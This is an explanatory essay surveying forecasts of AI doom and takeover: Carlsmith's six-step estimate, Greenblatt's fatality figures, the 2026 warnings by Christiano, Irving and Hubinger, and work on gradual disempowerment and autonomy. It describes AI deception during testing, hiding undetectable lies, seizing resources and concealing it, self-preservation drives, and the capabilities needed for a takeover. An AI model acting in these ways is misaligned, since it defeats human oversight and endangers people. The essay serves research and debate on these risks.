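These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could guarantee control, but they don't make disaster likely by themselves. Computer scientists have proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers can still prove it for many particular programs, because they choose what to write. Likewise, developers need one trustworthy system, not a method that works for every possible mind. A system's results can also be predictable when its individual actions aren't. For example, a weak chess player can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can predict that it will win.

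To get from imperfect control to near-certain doom, Yampolskiy relies on time. A superintelligence would have to remain safe indefinitely, and a small risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year, the chance of surviving a century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. The chance of catastrophe would reach 99% after about 460 years. To reach it within the hundred years that Yampolskiy and Fridman agreed to discuss, the risk would have to be about 4.5% a year.

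This calculation assumes that the risk is constant. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every year as people learned to manage the system, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk rose as AI became more capable, survival would be less likely than the calculation suggests.

The calculation also treats the years as independent, so that surviving one says nothing about the next. But people don't know how dangerous the system is to begin with. Suppose there is an even chance that it carries no risk at all and an even chance that it carries a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is now

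0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57,

or 57%, because each safe year makes it more likely that the system was safe all along.

Yampolskiy would reject the assumption that a superintelligence could carry no risk, and would doubt that people could keep reducing the danger from a system that kept changing itself. He may be right, but both replies depend on his claim that lasting control is impossible, and without that claim the small risks don't add up to 99%.

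## How forecasts of 10 to 50 percent are built up

Many researchers who take the arguments for doom seriously put its probability well below 90%, mostly between 10% and 50%. They agree that AI systems might seek power and that people might fail to stop them, but they think either could easily turn out otherwise. Few have published much of the reasoning behind their figures, so this section starts with one researcher who wrote his out in full.

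### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

Carlsmith considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly well what they could gain by taking power from people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system need not be superintelligent, because it has to excel at only some of these tasks.

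He gave each step a probability assuming all the earlier steps had come true. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that point.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
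| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until almost everyone has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

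His 40% for the third step is one of the main reasons his estimate is so far from Yudkowsky and Soares's. He agrees that it would be very hard to build an AI that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it encounters, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many bad systems before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but it would have to care about being released, expect to gain enough from it, and fool people who were looking for this kind of deception.

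He also considers the fifth step far from certain. A disaster costing a trillion dollars, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control. People could respond with recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban on certain systems. They have held back from human cloning, and several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that warnings will be enough, though. Like several people who replied to Barak, he worries that developers could train away only the misbehaviour they can see. An AI penalised for lying, for example, may learn to tell only lies that nobody will detect. Even if everyone knew about the problem, less careful developers might carry on. He compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions were still a problem when he wrote.

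The 5% is very rough. When Carlsmith put low and high values into the same calculation, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also doubted the estimate more generally, because he had a sense that stories this specific about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

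In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the steps. Fairly small changes could have done it. Raising the first step from 65% to 80%, the third from 40% to 55% and the fifth from 40% to 50% gives

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11.

The original 5% also allowed for a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build APS systems by 2070. If we assume that somebody will be able to, the estimate rises to 0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08, or 8%. This figure is fairer to compare with surveys that ask researchers to assume that very capable AI will exist.

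### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Six numbers below 100% usually have a small product. Someone who gave every step 90% would end up with

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

A person would need to give each step an average probability above 98% to reach the 90% that MIRI's leaders give. People are rarely that sure of anything about the future, so the number of steps in an argument could affect the final estimate as much as the content of the steps does.

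Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His favourite example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

The mistake is easy to make when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before you know which is true, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, so you might multiply and conclude that all three will fail with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct figure is

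0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.37.

The first failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, so it should make you expect the others. Carlsmith's method allows for this, because he judges each step assuming that the earlier ones have come true. But people struggle to imagine properly what they would believe in such a world, and he admits that he may have treated the steps as more independent than they are.

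He replies that an argument can have too few explicit steps as well as too many. Someone who forecasts "AI catastrophe" in one go may picture a vivid story and forget how many things have to happen in it. Some events do require many conditions, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. He got the same result when he estimated the chance that things would go well. These checks offer limited reassurance, because he had grown used to the six steps and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others, and compare their answers.

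The objection is a good reason to suspect that the true figure is higher than 5%, and Carlsmith himself regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, but the objection doesn't show how much higher the figure should be. Silver's error was mostly in the even odds he gave each stage, and anyone who disagrees with Carlsmith can likewise point to the step where they would use a different number. That is harder to do with a forecast that consists of a single percentage.

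### Takeover, deaths and extinction

Carlsmith's calculation ends with people losing power, and he leaves open how many of them would die. In a 2026 forum exchange Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people then living, on average, and gives a 25% chance that it would kill everyone. Together, these figures imply

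0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 for the expected share of people killed, and

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09 for the chance of extinction.

The first result, about 17%, is an average over very different futures, ranging from the most likely, in which AI doesn't take over and nobody dies this way, to the worst, in which everyone dies.

Greenblatt's 9% includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so an extinction in 2330 would count if it resulted from a takeover in 2034. He expects most of the deaths to come within a few years of the takeover, but thinks full extinction could take considerably longer.

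Greenblatt explains his two figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a side effect of building industry on a huge scale, which might boil the oceans, for instance. But he estimates that keeping people alive would delay the systems' expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, so an AI that cared about people even very slightly might do it.

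He gives about 85% to AI having at least this slight motivation, either because it cares a little itself or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for sparing people. There is then roughly a 20% chance that slight motivation isn't enough, for example because rival AIs are racing each other and none can afford the delay. This gives

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7,

so slight motivation saves people from the industrial expansion about 70% of the time. After some adjustments, including for AI that cares a good deal more, he puts extinction from this cause at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI that actively wants to kill people and about 5% for the fighting involved in seizing and keeping power, which brings the total to about 25%. Where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway. The overall share is then

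0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

His definition of death is also broader than usual. It includes an AI altering someone's mind so drastically, without their consent, that they become an extremely different person.

The answer depends heavily on the 85%, and there is little evidence for that figure. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. On that view, extinction after a takeover would be at least 85% likely, and Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would imply about a 30% chance of extinction instead of 9%. Two people who agree about the chance of a takeover could therefore differ more than threefold about the chance of extinction because one is more hopeful about aliens.

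Extinction also looks less likely than a loss of control when both are estimated by analogy. Freitas-Groff (2023) derived starting probabilities from groups of events that a takeover or extinction caused by AGI might plausibly belong to. The expected degree of AI control over the world came out far higher than the chance of human extinction. He calls this a rough, non-academic exercise, and the result depends on which events he counted as similar.

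In April 2023, Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for several bad outcomes. He gave a 22% chance to AI takeover and an 11% chance to most humans dying because of one. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons soon after the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. Together, these made a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in some way by then, which includes the takeovers and the deaths. His P(doom) could fairly be reported as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome is counted as doom.

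### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, several people who had worked at leading AI companies warned the public about extinction or loss of control. The table shows their expectations and those of Shlegeris, Hinton and Bengio.

| Researcher | Outcome and probability | Period | On building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | AI takeover, about 35% | Ten years | Did not discuss it in the exchange |
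| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone, no figure | By the end of the decade | Wants a coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone, more than 10% | Ten years | Still works at Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, about 10% | One year | Wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they are secure |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of superhuman AI, about 50% | No deadline | Wants a pause now |
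| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction, 10–20% | 30 years | Wants superintelligence prohibited until it is safe and the public agrees |
| Yoshua Bengio | Loss of human control, no figure | No deadline | Wants the same prohibition, and safer AI in the meantime |

Hinton and Bengio fully qualify as opponents of building superintelligence, though only until their conditions are met. Coxon and Irving come close, since both want progress to halt at least for a while. Christiano and Hubinger are not opponents, and both hold positions at companies trying to build superintelligence.

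Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to TechSpot, he had joined OpenAI in July 2023 and moved to Anthropic in July 2026. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he didn't call it fake.

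Much of this is testimony about what other people believe, and two of those people confirmed it. Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, said that Coxon was right and gave his own figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people suspected a marketing exercise, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing. That would be an odd motive for Coxon, who was leaving the industry. The three posts are good evidence that the fear inside these companies is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because colleagues who talk every day can easily share a mistake.

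Coxon's proposals were milder than his language. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he wanted AI developers to slow down together and thought the world might have to temporarily ban more capable models to avoid a global race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also asked other staff to rethink their work.

Hubinger's figure is higher than it looks, because he was forecasting the death of every human within ten years. If he accepted Greenblatt's view that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, he would have to put the chance of a takeover above

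0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4,

and higher still if extinction took longer than a decade. He may well think takeovers are deadlier than Greenblatt does. He considers the risk from current models low, according to Open's *‘AI could kill us all’*, and worries about superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement. He also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

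### Christiano's rising estimates

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions well, and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The day after Coxon resigned, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He said these numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

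He reasons that AI could take over all AI research within several months to several years. If the recursive self-improvement that follows is strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power, he thinks the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

His other reason is that companies train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward. An agent trained this way might come to pursue reward, or something that usually goes with it, by seizing resources and hiding what it had done. Christiano had long considered this possible in theory, and he thinks incidents in 2026 showed that it happens in practice.

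By November he had raised the one-year figure to about 10%, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports. He gave several other numbers that month, in a lecture series in Toronto and on a podcast, and journalists sometimes ran them together:

- a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government
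- roughly even odds of a takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can
- a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage

The first, from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), is about what AI could do. Christiano gives a lower chance of a takeover actually happening in that time, so he must think that even an AI with this much power might not use it, or that people might slow down before anyone builds one.

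The other two come from Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. The headline leaves out collateral damage, a term that could cover many outcomes. The article opens by presenting the even odds as Christiano's best case for "the next year or so", but his words in the article apply only to the most rapid development. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the figure for a three-year period, on the condition that companies take no proactive steps.

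According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon after. This is much weaker than the claim in the subheading of Wells's article that AI will probably kill most of us.

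He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This is less extreme than it sounds, because cancer causes only about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If AI kills a person with probability *p*, cancer kills them with probability of about 0.25 × (1 − *p*), so AI is the more likely cause once *p* passes 20%. For a young audience with decades to live, that roughly fits the estimates he had already given.

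A rise from 4% to 10% in two months is large, but it probably doesn't reflect a single discovery. He told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, and that period began before his September estimate. He had also warned that his numbers weren't stable, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

Christiano still doesn't oppose building superintelligence in principle. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and American companies would then be unable to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He thinks no single current approach has more than a 50 percent chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the plan amounts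 to hoping AI systems will find the solution themselves. He joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the company could significantly reduce the risk.

### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he doesn't say the deaths would come in that time.

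According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four types of skill to kill everyone: hacking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents. He points out that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these, and that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts. This is a reason to believe that AI could soon be capable of killing everyone, but not by itself a reason to believe that it would want to, or that the chance is 50% rather than 20% or 80%.

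Irving claims no precision for the number. He chose it because several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. As MIRI's lottery example shows, uncertainty alone doesn't justify 50%. But Irving could reach 50% in a better way. Suppose he finds two accounts of alignment equally convincing, and one implies a 90% chance of doom while the other implies 10%. His estimate would be

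0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A forecaster who knows the experts but can't tell which of them are right may end up with a view that nobody on either side shares. He should expect to move a long way from it if the debate is ever settled. Both sides can easily attack such a forecast, but it is probably the most honest one he can give.

Irving said in an interview that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. They intend to train models to have good character, use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and watch closely for deception. He thinks this combination could work, but he also thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects full superintelligence in about two to three years.

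### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton explains his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction the least, and he has called such estimates wild guesses. When he gave it in 2024, it covered the next 30 years. He had previously put the chance of AI taking over at roughly 50%, so he may have become more hopeful or may have been answering a narrower question. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, a 30% chance of takeover would mean a 15% chance of extinction, the middle of his range.

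Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies closest to building superintelligence, has given a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios. Hinton, who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, gives almost the same range, although Amodei's "catastrophic" may include outcomes short of extinction.

Bengio's case against agentic superintelligence, meaning superintelligent systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, rests on how such systems are designed and doesn't depend on a particular probability. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues argued that current training methods could give these systems goals nobody intended, including a drive to preserve themselves. They proposed building a "Scientist AI" instead. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would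 use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer was. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to judge whether an action proposed by another AI was too dangerous to allow.

Bengio is trying to make Carlsmith's second step fail. Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power, because so many useful tasks seem to need them. Much of the other 20% came from the possibility that tools without these properties would work just as well. If Bengio can make such tools good enough, fewer people will have a reason to build anything more dangerous. But an agent that acts without waiting for instructions will often be cheaper and faster than a system that only answers questions, and a developer could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking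 it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Bengio's safer design therefore works as an alternative to superintelligent agents only if something also stops people from building those agents, which is one reason for him to support a prohibition.

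## Opposition that rests on harms short of extinction

Carlsmith and Bengio worry about AI systems that seek power for themselves. Other researchers think AGI could do lasting damage even if every system did what its owner asked. Some of them doubt that extinction is likely or think it gets too much attention, while others see it as one possible end to a much slower decline. Only a few of these researchers want a ban, but the group's arguments provide reasons to oppose AGI that don't depend on AI turning against humanity.

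### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebellion or sudden jump in AI ability. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, much of the reason to keep people content disappears.

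In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People spend what they earn on what they want, so companies make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this link by pushing companies to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and it avoids most of the taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer will train for it, which makes the machines harder to replace. Wages may rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so even a decade of rising wages would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

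People could become richer and still lose economic power. Suppose output grows twentyfold while the share that goes to people, from wages, investments and benefits together, falls from 100% to 10%. Their income doubles, since 20 × 0.1 = 2, but nine-tenths of the economy now serves something other than human wants. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Now suppose that AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold. People's doubled income then buys

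2 / 20 = 0.1,

or a tenth of the land and energy it used to. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in the middle of a boom.

The political step of the argument follows the same logic. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which live mainly off income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to decide which laws to pass, draft them and interpret existing law.

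Rentier states are the best evidence for this step because they are real cases, but they don't all behave alike. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democratic governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote. Both examples suggest that strong institutions can go on serving people whose labour they don't need. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and hospitals, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. No government has yet been in the position of needing hardly any of its people, so there is no direct evidence of how it would treat them.

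The argument about culture is more speculative. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems created ideas and passed them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so the example shows only that AI can add to a culture that still depends on humans.

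### Why voters and owners might not correct course

People own the companies and elect the governments, so one might expect them to step in. Owners who insist on close human oversight, however, may pay for it. Take two companies of equal size. The cautious one keeps people in charge of decisions and grows by 10% a year, while its rival hands decisions to AI and grows by 20%. After 20 years the cautious company's share of their combined size is

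1.1²⁰ / (1.1²⁰ + 1.2²⁰) ≈ 0.15,

or 15%. Its owners have kept control of a company that matters much less. The rival's owners are richer but may no longer understand what their company does.

Voters could remove this disadvantage by requiring oversight of both companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will spend some of their profits to block such laws, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and that governments will fear falling behind other countries. If voters instead tax AI companies and share out the money, they will depend on the state for their income and lose the economic power they had over it.

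This is a good argument against assuming that redistribution solves everything, but it doesn't show that voters would fail. The tobacco companies delayed regulation for a long time and then lost many of the important battles. A delay that long could matter more with AI, because voters would have to act while the state still needed them. The outcome depends largely on how fast AI replaces people and whether the early losses are visible enough to make anyone act.

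*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an assumption shared by *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, that AI will keep improving without interruption while it disrupts society. AI development needs chip factories, cheap power, patient investors and customers with money. Mass unemployment could cause enough unrest, or reduce spending enough, to stall that development before AI had replaced most workers. People would suffer, but they would keep some bargaining power and so avoid disempowerment. The objection is weaker if AI companies can survive by selling mainly to governments and one another.

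Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and think extinction could plausibly follow, since keeping people alive takes a lot of resources. They also say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. They propose measuring how much influence people have left, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control, but they don't conclude that nobody should build AGI. Someone who doubted that these measures would work could reasonably oppose building it until there was a better plan.

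### Concentration of power

In that scenario, nobody may end up in charge. AGI could also put a few people firmly in charge, and better alignment would make this easier because their machines would follow their instructions. Most of the safety leaders at the February 2026 summit wanted more work on this danger.

Even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers and police come from the population, and if a government treats the population too badly, they may overthrow the government or let somebody else do so. Individuals can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an automated army would weaken both limits. AI officials that stayed under control also wouldn't build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

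A company might gain this kind of power by automating AI research before its rivals do. Suppose it is six months ahead when it succeeds, and that automation makes progress ten times faster. By the time the nearest rival automates its own research, the leader has made

0.5 × 10 = 5

years' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival is still only six months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as wide. Whether the leader could turn this into lasting control depends on what it did in those six months, and on how much its rivals managed to copy or steal.

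*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, one of whom was particularly worried about such a "winner-take-all" race. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe risks, but the sample was far from random. Field's team invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. The team looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but people who have written about an "intelligence explosion" are unusually likely to worry about one.

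The abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews. By comparison, 18 participants worried that automated research would amplify every other risk, and 17 that it would move too fast to control. Some of the 18 may have counted concentrated power among those other risks, but most participants apparently didn't mention it specifically.

The abstract's other leading concern is rapid progress out of public view. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with AI that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it to themselves and a fifth expected them to release it. (The abstract says 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use", a higher count that Field and colleagues don't explain.) Releasing such a system would help a company's competitors and give up scarce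 computing power. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected public release mostly thought companies would need the revenue. A researcher at one company thought the FBI would raid any developer that tried to hoard such a system, which might stop the company from dominating but would give the government a great deal of power.

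In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their employers encouraged this. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles, such as getting AI to recognise a truly original idea.

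People at the companies have watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, so they may have better evidence than academics. But people who believe in AGI are also more likely to take jobs there, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The study included seven current company researchers and nine academics, too few to separate these explanations. If companies keep their best systems secret, academics will have even less evidence, and the divide will probably widen.

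A strict ban on AGI could concentrate power, which is the harm some opponents want to prevent. Some participants thought that enforcing firm limits on AI research would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Several preferred requiring companies to report what they were doing. Such rules would help outsiders notice a dangerous lead, but wouldn't by themselves stop anyone from using it.

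### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind AGI

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of the people who prepare its training data. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the best known of these researchers, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google fired her in 2020. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she asks why so many people treat AGI as an obvious goal.

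Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to transform the human body and mind, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that these ideas have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the same prejudices persist in the movement to build AGI. Gebru and Torres expect this movement to produce systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while companies talk about "safety" to avoid accountability.

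Torres explained how longtermism can push present harms aside in a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* One estimate puts the number of possible future people at 10⁵⁸. If an action had a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing that future, its expected benefit would be

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives,

which is hundreds of millions of times the 1.3 billion people Torres counts as living in poverty. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic can justify neglecting almost any present problem. Gebru gives the example of Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing output from ChatGPT, one of whom said that the effects on his mental state had cost him his family.

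The criticism works well against people who reason this way, but many warnings about extinction don't depend on concern for future people. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of over 800 million lives, which could alarm someone who had never heard of longtermism. The history of an idea also can't establish whether it is true. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Gebru says that Hinton and Bengio weren't originally part of these movements, so their alarm needs some other explanation. She suspects that people in the movements influenced them, but they might also have found the arguments convincing.

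Gebru and Torres partly agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, though Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building one. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn to control a superintelligence, and want to build one once they have. Torres thinks lasting control is impossible, and that even a controllable superintelligence would lead to digital "posthumans" replacing our species. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, a stricter position than MIRI's.

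### Systems too general to test

The second half of Gebru and Torres's case is about safety testing and doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, and Gebru and Torres write in their abstract (reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society) that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru compares ordinary speech recognition programs with OpenAI's Whisper. An ordinary program should turn speech into the same words as text, so anyone can check whether it has worked. Such programs make mistakes, but in her account they didn't use to invent whole passages. Whisper, a larger model that does several speech and translation tasks, turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a claim that he had killed people with a "terror knife". Doctors have reportedly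 used it to transcribe notes about patients. A chatbot is even harder to test, because it can receive almost any input and produce almost any output.

Gebru expects the pursuit of one model for everything to produce worse tools and drive out better ones. When Meta announced a model that it said could translate 200 languages, some investors told small companies working on African languages to close. She would like such organisations to share data and computing power, and to keep building tools for the languages they know.

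A hospital could test a general model on the one job it needs done, and reject the model if it made things up. Society also licenses doctors without testing them on every patient they might meet. Both replies are reasonable for a system that people use for known tasks under supervision, but they are much less reassuring for AGI that chooses its own tasks, because nobody can list in advance the situations it will face. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio likewise argue in the journal *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Bengio and Gebru therefore have much the same worry about testing, although they disagree about extinction.

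### Autonomy, and AGI as a goal

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to autonomy more than to intelligence. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between options, picks tools and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can prevent a system from contacting strangers by giving it no way to do so. A model that writes its own code might find a way they hadn't foreseen.

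More autonomy also gives errors more chances to build up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 50-step task without error with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Mitchell and colleagues expect agents to leak private information, criminals to get hold of them, and people to trust them too much. People could die where agents control weapons or perform surgery. A person who checked an agent's work halfway through might catch a mistake. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

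The paper gives two slightly inconsistent definitions of full autonomy. The text refers to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", while the table of levels includes any system that creates and runs new code. A programming assistant that works inside a sealed test environment is fully autonomous only by the second definition. It may also be much safer than a less autonomous agent with access to a bank account. A ban would have to consider what a system can affect as well as whether it writes its own code.

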